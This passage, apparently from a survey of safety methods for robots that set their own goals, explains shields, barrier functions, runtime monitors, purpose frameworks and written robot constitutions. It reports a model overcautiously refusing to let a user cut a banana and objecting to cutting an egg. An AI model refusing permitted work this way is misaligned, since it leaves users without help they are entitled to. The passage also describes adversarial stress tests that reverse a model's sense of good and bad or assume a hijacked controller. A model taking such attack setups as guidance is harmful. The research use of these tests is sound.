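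If the real surroundings do only what the model allows, the system will never break the rule during or after learning. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks an action only if a violation could follow. These guarantees hold whatever the learner's goal. They don't cover events outside the model, so if a model of a kitchen assumes that glasses stay where the robot put them, the shield may fail when a cat moves one.

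In the researchers' simulations, a car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall when it had a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without lowering its score. Because the learners in these experiments had fixed tasks, the proof is better evidence that a shield would work for a robot whose goals change.

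A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. With replacement, the learner may never learn to avoid the unsafe action because it never experiences the result, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the main drawback to be that someone has to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when.

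### Barriers that slow the robot down

A shield of this kind works with a limited number of separate states, such as ranges of water level. For smooth movement, engineers often use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

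where α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The robot may move towards the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose the kitchen robot must stay at least half a metre from a child. Let *h* be the distance between them in metres minus 0.5, and let α(*h*) be 0.5*h* per second. If the child stands still, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5*h* metres per second. If she walks towards it, that limit falls by her speed.

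| Distance | *h* | Limit if the child stands still | Limit if she approaches at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | Approach at up to 0.5 m/s | Approach at up to 0.1 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.6 | Approach at up to 0.3 m/s | Back away at 0.1 m/s or faster |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | Approach at up to 0.1 m/s | Back away at 0.3 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Come no closer | Back away at 0.4 m/s or faster |

The limits are the same whether the robot is bringing a child a drink or trying to practise with her toy. If the child stayed still and the robot always approached as fast as the limits allowed, *h* would halve about every 1.4 seconds and never reach zero.

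To apply the limit, a safety filter takes the command *u*₀ from the robot's main controller and finds the permitted command *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². A command that already meets the limit goes through unchanged. Ames and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe region will never leave it if its commands always satisfy the inequality and change smoothly enough. The proof assumes that the equations for the robot's movement are right, that the robot knows its own state, and that its motors can always carry out some permitted command. The last assumption fails if the robot has to retreat from the child but its back is to a wall.

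Real robots meet these assumptions only approximately. Noise or an error in the model can push a robot past the limit, though the same inequality then makes it return. In a hardware test reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value briefly fell below zero, but an extra margin of distance prevented a collision while the filter corrected the violation.

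Motor limits matter too, as Ames and colleagues show with a two-wheeled Segway that had to stay within 15 degrees of upright. A Segway that is tipping fast may be impossible to catch even at 10 degrees, so the engineers calculated a smaller safe region that took into account its speed, its rate of tipping and the power of its motors. They then told the Segway to lean further than 15 degrees. With the filter on, it stayed within the limit and stayed up when somebody kicked it, whereas without the filter it fell over.

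Barriers can also enforce limits other than distance. In another experiment, six small robots had to monitor an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. One barrier required each robot to keep enough charge to reach a charging station, and others kept it from hitting obstacles. The controller could let the monitoring get worse when necessary, but it could not relax the limits on charge and collisions. A robot that sets its own goals could use the same arrangement, with its current goal in place of the monitoring.

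### A backup controller

The engineers could calculate the Segway's safe region in advance because only three quantities mattered. For more complicated machines, this quickly becomes impractical. Runtime assurance can avoid the calculation by pairing the main controller with a simpler backup, such as one that brakes, and a monitor that switches to the backup when needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved a student pilot in Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

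In the simplest version, the monitor predicts the state that the next command will put the machine in. If that state is safe, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) calls this a Simplex filter.

A state is safe in this sense only if the backup could keep the machine out of danger from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but certainly will. A vehicle that can brake at *a* metres per second squared and is *d* metres from a wall has to keep its speed *v* at or below √(2*ad*). The kitchen robot, braking at 1 m/s² from half a metre away, can travel at up to 1 m/s and still stop in time. For a more complicated machine, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the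 predicted state and confirm that it ends safely, such as at a standstill.

The guarantee holds for any main controller, including a learning system that nobody fully understands. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to repeat the work when the main controller changes. For a robot that keeps changing its goals, this is probably the method's greatest advantage. The guarantee still depends on the model used for prediction. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at half the expected rate, it will hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup.

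### Recognising what needs protection

A filter can keep a robot half a metre from a child only if the robot can tell where the child is. No sensor directly measures whether a glass is fragile or a letter is private, so a filter can protect them only after a person or another program has labelled them.

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that most filters assume people already know the hazards. Designers also have to translate a general aim into quantities a filter can check, and may lose part of the aim's meaning. For example, keeping a person safe can depend on distance, force, temperature and what the robot is carrying. Half a metre may be far enough away for a robot carrying a sponge but too close for one carrying a pan of boiling water.

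Recent systems use AI models to do some of the recognising. They add filters to robots that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built for a robot arm, the limit is worked out as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and the instruction and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
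2. An object detector finds the carton in the picture, and depth cameras locate it in space.
3. The software encloses the carton in one ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and the arm's gripper in another.
4. A barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart, changing the movements from the main model as little as possible.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on 16 tasks, each in two versions, one with obstacles near the target and one with obstacles directly in the arm's path. They ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. They report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Both may have improved because a robot that knocks things over often spoils its own task.

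They also prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the vision-language model picks the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it, but neither condition is certain to hold. The system selects only one obstacle, so a second glass behind the carton is unprotected. To remove stray measurements, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which could include the spout of a teapot. The proof covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit something.

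Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. On the same set of tasks, the arm avoided collisions in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 23.1% without a filter, and it completed more tasks. They also ran the filter on a real arm among moving obstacles and people who got in its way. Even with the filter, the simulated arm hit something in almost 9% of attempts, so a barrier function doesn't by itself ensure that a robot won't collide with anything.

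These filters can limit more than distance. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions for semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is. For example, such a filter could keep a full cup from passing over a laptop. The calculation that keeps the cup away is as reliable as before, but it protects the laptop only if another model has recognised the laptop.

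A filter can also make the main model less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that the filter's corrections can take a robot into positions absent from its training demonstrations, where its next command may be poor. The paper addresses this by training the robot on more varied demonstrations.

### When stopping is not enough

Suppose a child sits down in front of the cupboard while the kitchen robot is putting mugs away. The main controller keeps commanding it forward, the filter reduces its speed to zero, and the robot waits half a metre from her until she gets up. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* explains that a safety filter considers only the current state, has no model of the task and relies on the main controller to make progress. A robot that picks goals by learning progress would probably move on, since it isn't getting better at anything while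 it waits, but one sent to fetch medicine would need a planner that detects the obstruction and finds another way.

An early design included such a connection. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built a prototype of their veto for autonomous weapons that enforces the rules of engagement as well as the laws of war. When this governor blocks an attack, it substitutes a null response, so the weapon doesn't fire. It also warns the human operator and notifies the planning system, which can look for another plan.

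Just Security's account of Arkin's 2009 book contrasts the governor with two of his other proposals. One restricts the options before the robot chooses, like a shield that supplies a list of safe actions. The other reviews the robot's actions afterwards and updates its constraints. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the architecture could also work for service robots, and that his group had developed a version for health care. He told Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use the architecture.

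A veto works well for a weapon because holding fire is nearly always permissible. A household robot may have no equally safe way of doing nothing. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots* warns that sudden braking can spill a hot drink, a dropped object can hurt somebody, and a robot that freezes mid-movement may fall over. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation, such as putting a pan down before stopping.

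Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot for cases where a person will come to harm unless the robot acts. Every half second, a simulator predicted the results of about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead, both for the robot and for anyone nearby. Each result received a danger score, for example 10 for falling into a hole and 4 for a slow collision. If its choice made no difference to the person's safety, the robot took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it took the action least dangerous for the person, even at some risk to itself.

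The researchers used small wheeled robots in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. Robot A, which had the simulator, had to reach a goal on the other side. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and headed straight for the hole, which it couldn't detect. In every run, A left its route, got in H's way so that H turned aside, and then continued to its goal. The setup removed most of the difficulty of perception, because an external tracking system located the robots and the researchers told A where the hole was. The simulator ran on a laptop with a fixed model of the arena, so A could not have responded to a new hazard.

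They then added another stand-in for a human, so that two robots were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although there was time to reach one. Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post that A sometimes started towards one robot, turned towards the other and lost too much time. It recalculated every half second, and its controller had no memory to keep it to its earlier choice. A rule to finish any rescue it started would probably have helped. Winfield had deliberately given A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule.

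## Shaping what the robot wants

A safety filter can stop the kitchen robot's arm before it hits a wine glass, but the robot's learning-progress score still favours glasses, so it will reach for them again. Some researchers instead try to change the motivation itself, so that the robot takes up something else. According to van Lier and colleagues, the strength of this approach is that it redirects a robot's autonomy without reducing it. They also point out that the robot must then work out which action is right, and engineers may never be able to build one sophisticated enough to do that.

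### Purposes, needs and missions

The purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues describes this kind of motivation in detail. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, stated without reference to a particular setting, such as "sort the fruit into containers." A goal is a state of a particular setting that fulfils the purpose. For example, the goal could be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one shop, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

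The robot must have an internal version of each purpose, which Baldassarre and colleagues call a robot purpose or a desire. Some desires are needs, which designers hardwire before anyone uses the robot. A need can keep the battery charged, protect people or, in the case of intrinsic motivation, make the robot learn. It can also be as simple as a reflex that turns the robot away from obstacles. Other desires are missions, which the robot acquires while it operates. It may learn a mission from a user's instructions or demonstrations, or create one itself to serve a need or mission it already has. Designers can also build in a need to ask users for missions.

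The owner of the kitchen robot might give it the mission "learn to handle the mugs and bowls". The robot would still decide whether to stack bowls or hang up mugs, and when to move on. Those goals would be self-set, but within a range she had chosen.

Because purposes don't depend on a setting, they can cover things their designer never considered. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a ban on harming living beings could protect animals unknown to the designer. The robot would still have to recognise an unfamiliar animal as a living being. They treat this as a separate problem called grounding, which means turning a desire into goals for the robot's current setting. The other separate problems in the framework are ranking desires, matching them to what people want, and learning the skills to fulfil them.

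### When robot and user mean the same thing

Let *U*(*d*) be the states of a setting *d* that fulfil the user's purpose, as far as she can observe them. Let *R*(*d*) be the states that satisfy the robot's corresponding desire, as far as it can observe them. The two are aligned if

*U*(*d*) = *R*(*d*).

The robot's desire and the user's purpose must be satisfied by the same states of the world. Suppose the user wants clean mugs in the cupboard, but the robot's camera can't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. A cupboard full of dirty mugs then belongs to *R*(*d*) but not to *U*(*d*). The camera's limits can leave the robot misaligned even if it understood every word of the user's request.

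Baldassarre and colleagues list three ways to bring a robot's goals in line with people's. Designers can hardwire a desire, but then they have to specify correctly what people will want from the robot. A user can describe her purpose in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. The robot can also infer her purpose from examples, or discover possible results and ask her to approve them. Both take up her time, and a few examples rarely show exactly what she wants. Three blue mugs on a shelf could mean "mugs go on the shelf" or "blue things go on the shelf".

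How much the robot has to learn depends on the kind of purpose. If the owner wants a mug put away, the robot only needs to reach one suitable state reliably. If she wants it to get good at handling crockery so that she can give it specific jobs later, it should be able to reach as many suitable states as possible. For the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues measure success by the robot's average competence over all the states that fulfil the purpose. An open-ended learner suits this kind of purpose better because nobody has to tell it which job comes first.

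The alignment condition is less suited to constraints. For simplicity, the framework mainly covers end states and leaves out ongoing processes and the maintenance of a state. Judged only by the end state, a robot that opens the guest's bag, examines everything in it and closes it again has done nothing wrong, because the room is exactly as it was. Designers could add the bag's history to the state description, such as whether the robot has opened it, but someone would first have to realise that this mattered.

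### Weighing one desire against another

A robot with several desires needs a way to choose between them, which Baldassarre and colleagues call arbitration. In a strict hierarchy, the robot satisfies its most important desire first and considers the next one only after that. In soft arbitration, each desire *i* has a priority πᵢ, which is a weight, and a utility *u*ᵢ, which scores the situation by that desire alone. When the robot can pursue its desires together, it looks for the situation with the highest total

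Σᵢ πᵢ*u*ᵢ.

The example of the robot that visits its user at night also has a version with these weights. At first, the mission of being near her during the day has a priority of 10 and recharging has a priority of 2, so the robot spends its days with her and risks running out of power. At night the mission adds no utility, so the robot goes to the charger, but on one trip it passes her bed and disturbs her. She then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. After that, the robot visits during the day, recharges when its battery gets low, and leaves her alone at night.

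An example with made-up utilities shows why the new weights help. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, while recharging has a utility that rises from 0 with a full battery to 4 with an almost empty one. Under the old weights, a visit is worth 10 and recharging at most 8, so the robot never recharges in the daytime if it could visit instead. Under the new weights, a visit is worth 5, so the robot chooses recharging once its utility passes 2.5.

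Baldassarre and colleagues advise people to correct the balance between desires by changing priorities rather than utilities, because utilities rank the situations within a single desire. But lowering a priority can also weaken a ban. In their own example, the penalty for night visits belongs to the same mission as the reward for daytime visits, so the priority multiplies both. If a night visit has a utility of −2, the penalty is 10 points at a priority of 5. If the user later wants less company and lowers the priority to 1, the penalty shrinks to 2 points, and the robot has less reason to let her sleep. Making the ban a separate desire would prevent this.

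Even then, a large enough gain can outweigh a soft penalty, such as the 10-point penalty for a night visit in the earlier version of the example. Suppose the user later adds a 12-point mission to bring the laundry to the bedroom and forgets to limit it to the daytime.

| Plan for the night | Penalty | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away and recharge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit and recharge | −10 | 1 | −9 |
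| Visit and deliver the laundry | −10 | 12 | 2 |

A robot that adds up points will deliver the laundry and may wake her. The penalty for waking her seemed large enough when she chose it, but whether it works depends on every other reward the robot has. This is a particular problem for an open-ended robot, because it can create missions with their own utilities, which nobody may have compared with the penalty. If letting her sleep has strict priority instead, the robot rejects both visits, however many points they would bring.

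Strict priority also has drawbacks. The robot can't accept a tiny loss on a higher desire for a huge gain on a lower one. If letting the user sleep comes first, the robot won't wake her when the washing machine floods the kitchen, unless somebody has ranked floods above sleep. Each exception needs a place in the ranking. A desire near the top can also make the robot neglect everything below it. If recharging ranks above visiting and counts as satisfied only at 100%, the robot will return to the charger whenever it has used a little power. Designers can avoid this by setting a threshold, such as 20% charge, but they have to choose it well.

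When desires conflict and the robot can pursue only one of them, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that it could choose at random, with the odds favouring desires that have a high priority and utility. The probability of choosing desire *i* would be

exp(βπᵢ*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βπⱼ*u*ⱼ),

where a larger β makes the robot choose the highest-scoring desire more consistently. This keeps lesser desires from being neglected, which is useful for chores. It works badly for constraints. Suppose keeping quiet at night scores 10, noisy practice scores 5 and β is 1. The robot will choose noisy practice about once in 150 decisions. If it makes 20 such decisions a night, it will wake somebody about once a week.

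A robot's priorities can also change as it operates, for example with how often it has recently succeeded. *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* (Romero, Bellas and Duro) is also about balancing the drives of open-ended robots. Adjustable priorities make sense for desires that compete for the robot's time, but they could be dangerous for a constraint, because a robot that kept failing to be quiet might start to treat quietness as less important. A sensible design would probably put a few limits in a strict, fixed hierarchy and let the robot trade off everything else.

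Baldassarre and colleagues offer the framework as theory, and the visits to the sleeping user are a thought experiment. The researchers leave developing methods for each of the four problems to future work.

### Steering what a robot practises

A related experiment tested one part of the idea. The European project PILLAR-Robots, which supported the framework, also supported Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*. They built a system that uses a spoken purpose to direct a robot's practice before the user gives it any particular task. It works as follows:

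1. The user states a purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects", and software turns her speech into text.
2. An object detector lists what is on the table.
3. A language model picks the objects that are relevant to the purpose.
4. The robot's arm starts its practice near one of those objects.
5. The robot explores for a reward with three equal parts. One part is for situations where its predictions are uncertain, one is for getting within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and one is for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

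The researchers tested this on a simulated arm surrounded by three cubes and two boxes. The purpose concerned either the blue cube or the green one, and the red cube was always a distraction. Afterwards they gave the robot 24 goals, each as a picture. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight putting one in a box.

They compared the system with LEXA, a method that explores without a purpose, and with their own version of ALAN, which favours actions that change the surroundings. The new system did clearly better on goals involving the cube in its purpose. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other two methods had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube.

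A user would want that trade-off, but the test was small, with three training runs for each condition and nine for LEXA. Picking out blue objects also takes hardly any reasoning about purposes. Besides the purpose, the robot had the help of starting near the right cube and earning a reward for lifting it. A comparison with a robot that people guided towards each goal would show how much performance the robot lost by choosing its own goals. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* includes such a baseline for sorting fruit, in which the robot received a reward for every helpful action.

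The system also steers the robot towards things but never away from them. The robot gets no extra reward for touching the red cube, but it gets no penalty either, and uncertainty about the cube still adds to its reward. In the kitchen, telling the robot to "learn to handle the mugs" would probably mean fewer broken glasses, because it would spend less time near them. An owner who wanted no broken glasses would still need a penalty or a filter.

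People's preferences can steer exploration away from behaviour as well as towards it. Typically, a person watches two recordings of a robot and chooses the one she prefers. Software then fits a score *r* to her choices, often by assuming that she prefers recording A to recording B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If behaviour A scores 2 points more than behaviour B, the person should choose A about 88% of the time. The robot can combine this score with its intrinsic reward, so that it looks for new behaviour that the person would also like. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* also used preferences of this kind.

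The score depends on which recordings the person has seen. If they all show the robot handling mugs, its score for climbing on a stool is little more than a guess. Novelty rewards push the robot towards unfamiliar behaviour, where the score is least reliable, so people would have to keep comparing new recordings as the robot learned. Baldassarre and colleagues add that human preferences are often inconsistent and depend on context. An owner who likes to watch the robot stack mugs in the afternoon may hate the noise at midnight.

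### A household agent with values

In the purpose framework, people supply missions as well as built-in needs. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a set of values and lets it find its own household tasks. The agent, ValuePlanner, draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The researchers reduced the theory's ten categories to seven for an agent that lives alone in a simulated home: physiological security, environmental security, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Environmental security includes keeping the home in order, and enrichment includes the satisfaction of everyday rituals such as tidying up before relaxing.

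Each agent has a persona, a list of weights **w** that says how much it cares about each value. At each step, its action changes the seven values by the amounts Δ**V**ₜ. The agent tries to maximise

Σₜ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ,

the total change after weighting. The changes are meant to be objective, so two personas should agree that an action made the kitchen cleaner by a certain amount and differ only in how much that matters.

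Suppose, with made-up numbers, that stacking wine glasses adds 3 to stimulation and subtracts 2 from stewardship, while wiping the counter adds 2 to stewardship. A persona that weights stewardship at 3 and stimulation at 1 scores stacking at −3 and wiping at 6, so it wipes the counter. A persona that weights stewardship at 1 and stimulation at 4 scores them at 10 and 2, so it stacks the glasses. Both personas are acting on their values, but the owner would want only the first.

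A language model proposes a series of subgoals that should raise the total. Each subgoal must be a lasting result, such as a full cup, rather than a temporary one, such as standing next to the tap. The model then acts as a critic and checks whether other subgoals would serve the persona better. A conventional planning program turns each subgoal into actions. If the planner proves that no sequence of actions can reach the subgoal, the language model has to find out what went wrong. The model also reconsiders the remaining subgoals after each success, so an agent already at the fridge might take out the milk it will need later. To keep the agent from endlessly repeating a task such as wiping a clean table, similar actions add less to the total each time.

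Task success is a poor measure for an agent with no assigned task, so Zhang and colleagues measure how much value the agent gains over time, how well its behaviour fits its persona, and how varied its actions are. In TongSim, a simulated household, ValuePlanner balanced competing values and carried out coherent long-term activities of its own. The comparison agents, which followed instructions or reacted to needs such as hunger, did not.

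These results support the design as a way to produce self-directed behaviour, but they provide little evidence about human constraints. The measures compare the agent with its assigned persona, not with what a person in the house would accept, so an agent with a reckless persona could score well on all three. The total is also a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in stimulation can offset any loss of stewardship. The planner checks whether a plan is possible, but not whether anybody would allow it.

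The researchers also removed much of what constraints are for when they adapted Schwartz's list. They dropped universalism (care for everyone) because it had no natural place in the daily life of an agent living alone. They merged benevolence (roughly, caring for others) and conformity (roughly, following rules) into stewardship, because with nobody else there, both meant looking after the home. In a real home, an agent that likes things tidy can behave very differently from one that respects people's rules. The tidy agent might well empty a guest's bag to put the contents away.

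### Norms that a robot learns from people

Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, doubt that anyone can install the right values in advance. Santucci also helped develop the purpose framework. Pianca and Santucci share Rolf and Crook's objections to lists of rules. They add that many norms vary between cultures and some are tacit, so people notice them only when somebody follows or breaks them. For example, few hosts would think to tell a robot not to stare at a crying guest.

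Pianca and Santucci's main objection is that a long list of strict rules would make a robot predictable, and they regard high predictability as a sign of automation. This seems overstated, since a robot that reliably stays out of the bedroom can still act unpredictably in the kitchen. They would still build in some fundamental ethical principles, so they disagree with the designers of rules mostly about how much the rules can cover.

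Pianca and Santucci propose that robots should acquire the rest through interdependence, meaning that robots and people depend on each other in a shared social setting. In their view, a robot becomes autonomous in such a setting through its dependence on people, whereas many roboticists equate autonomy with independence from supervision. The robot first learns from people what is appropriate in a particular place, and only then can they safely leave it to act with less supervision, much as children learn manners before their parents let them visit friends alone.

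They claim that continuous interaction will guarantee the emergence of shared practices and ethical principles, but it could also teach a robot bad norms. If the members of a family shout at their cleaner, read each other's letters and kick the dog, a robot that learns from them what is normal will pick up shared practices that are unethical. Even decent people often behave worse than they think they should, so a robot that copied their conduct would pick up their lapses along with their principles. A user could also teach a robot bad behaviour on purpose.

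Correction by other people would help, but only if the robot meets them and gives their objections some weight. The neighbours might never speak to it. Learning in several homes would make it less likely to copy the habits of one bad household, though it could also make it less sensitive to the local differences that Pianca and Santucci want robots to respect. The built-in principles are a better defence against the worst lessons. A robot with a fixed rule against hurting animals wouldn't start kicking the neighbours' dog because its owner did. Designers have to give these principles strict priority over what the robot learns, or enough bad examples could outweigh them.

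Tacit norms pose a further difficulty for a robot that explores. If people notice a norm only when somebody breaks it, the robot may have to break it to find out that it exists. This does little harm when the robot interrupts a conversation, but more when it reads a guest's diary aloud. The kitchen robot also does much of its practising while everyone is at work, so nobody is there to object. Pianca and Santucci acknowledge that most research on intrinsic motivation has used robots in places without people. Their proposal would require the robot to do its early learning around people who can correct it.

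## Written rules that the robot interprets

A robot's owner can write rules in English for the robot's own language model to apply, so that the robot doesn't have to learn a norm by breaking it. She could write "leave guests' belongings alone" without defining a guest or listing what guests carry. Such a rule applies even to activities that nobody has thought of, but it protects a guest's bag only if the model understands the rule and acts on it.

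Isaac Asimov anticipated this idea in his Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that conflicts with the First Law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. In the story, people on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a substance they need from a dangerous site. Speedy runs in circles at the distance where its need to obey the order balances its need to avoid the danger. It stops circling only when a man deliberately puts himself in danger, because the First Law overrides the other two.

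Asimov's laws don't specify how much danger excuses a robot from an order, or what counts as harm. Many of his plots depend on gaps like these. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a robot that took the First Law literally might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. They also recall a more basic objection that roboticists raised in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but the laws are as ambiguous as before.

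### AutoRT

Google DeepMind tried written rules on a fleet of robots that proposed their own tasks. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, wanted varied training data from real offices and kitchens, and had too few people to think up tasks for every robot. Most of the robots had wheels, a camera and one arm. They worked as follows:

1. The robot drove to a place with objects it might handle.
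2. A vision-language model described the scene and named five objects in it.
3. A language model read the description and a list of rules, and proposed tasks.
4. The language model then screened the proposals against the same rules. It either rejected a task or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned control model called RT-2, or a person operating the arm remotely.
5. The system chose one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

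Ahn and colleagues called the list of rules a robot constitution. It began with a version of Asimov's laws. The researchers dropped the clause about inaction because the robots could do little to prevent harm, and put self-protection above obedience because people might ask for tasks that would damage the robots. A second group of rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. A third described the robot's limits, such as having one arm and lifting nothing heavier than a book. People could also add a theme, such as gardening.

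Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four buildings, with more than 20 robots running at once at peak. The picking program made about 95% of the attempts, and 21% of those succeeded. Most of the tasks the robots chose were therefore simple ones, such as picking up a sponge.

One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Somebody had to keep the robots in sight unless a barrier surrounded them. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, each robot had an emergency stop button, and the robots paused if the force on their joints became too high. Because of these other safeguards, the seven months of operation don't show how well the written rules would have worked alone.

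The researchers also checked the screening separately on a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 of which they judged unsafe or impossible. The language model rejected 17 of those, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all meant for human operators, who refused to carry them out. Ahn and colleagues attribute the misses to the instructions for these tasks, which had asked for complex and creative ideas.

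A harder test used five scenes containing people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals, and varied the instructions for proposing and screening tasks. The table shows how many of the tasks remaining at each stage were safe.

| Instructions for proposing tasks | Before screening | After screening without the rules | After screening with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose harmful tasks | 13 of 49 | 11 of 43 | 13 of 15 |
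| No rules | 9 of 50 | 5 of 34 | 8 of 14 |
| Follow the constitution | 35 of 50 | 26 of 39 | 25 of 30 |

The rules clearly helped both when the model proposed tasks and when it screened them. But screening with the rules removed only 10 of 15 unsafe tasks when the model had already been given the rules for proposing tasks, compared with 34 of 36 when it had been instructed to propose harmful ones. The numbers are small, but one plausible explanation is that a model that proposes an unsafe task despite having the rules has probably misjudged the task, and may well misjudge it again when checking its own proposal.

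### Constitutions generated from examples

A short list written by hand can't mention every household hazard, so Sermanet and colleagues had AI models generate the rules. The models added something dangerous to an ordinary photograph, such as a chainsaw on a table, described what a robot might do wrong there, and wrote a rule against it. Software then merged the rules into a constitution. A language model could also repeatedly look for cases in which a rule would give a bad result and add amendments to deal with them.

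When the researchers applied this to Asimov's First Law, the amendment required the robot to minimise harm, so that it could perform the operation. This also turned a hard constraint into a soft one, because the robot may now injure somebody if it expects to prevent a greater injury. The patient's safety then depends on how well the robot predicts the results.

To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. They drew on pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with people's judgements. The researchers tested 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, once normally and once in an adversarial mode, where they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution.

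| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is far above the 58.6% without a constitution, but most of that gain comes from the adversarial mode. The longest constitution, roughly the length of a short novel, added only about four points in normal use. Its detail mattered more when the model's own judgement was bad. Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the rule "do not exit the fenced area", which a model can apply without any idea of what is good. A rule to act as a good person would is useless if the model has good and bad reversed.

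A model can misread a rule while trying to follow it. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let a user cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They want people to review and edit every generated constitution before a robot uses it.

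They also propose a separate "safety brain" that would check instructions before they reach the robot's body. They didn't build the full system, but they tested a second model as a checker on seven dangerous driving commands, assuming an attacker had already taken over the main model. The checker caught five of the seven without a constitution or any special prompting. Several versions caught all seven, including one that had no constitution but was reminded that the situation was real and had to reason step by step. Seven cases are too few to rank the versions, but they suggest that adding a checker helps.

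A robot needs to do more than recognise bad instructions. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that only ask a robot to accept or refuse an instruction. A robot told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on should turn off the stove, but these tests don't check whether it would.

### Newer models

An updated benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes video and the limits of particular robot bodies. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that further training in reasoning about safety produced the best results so far.

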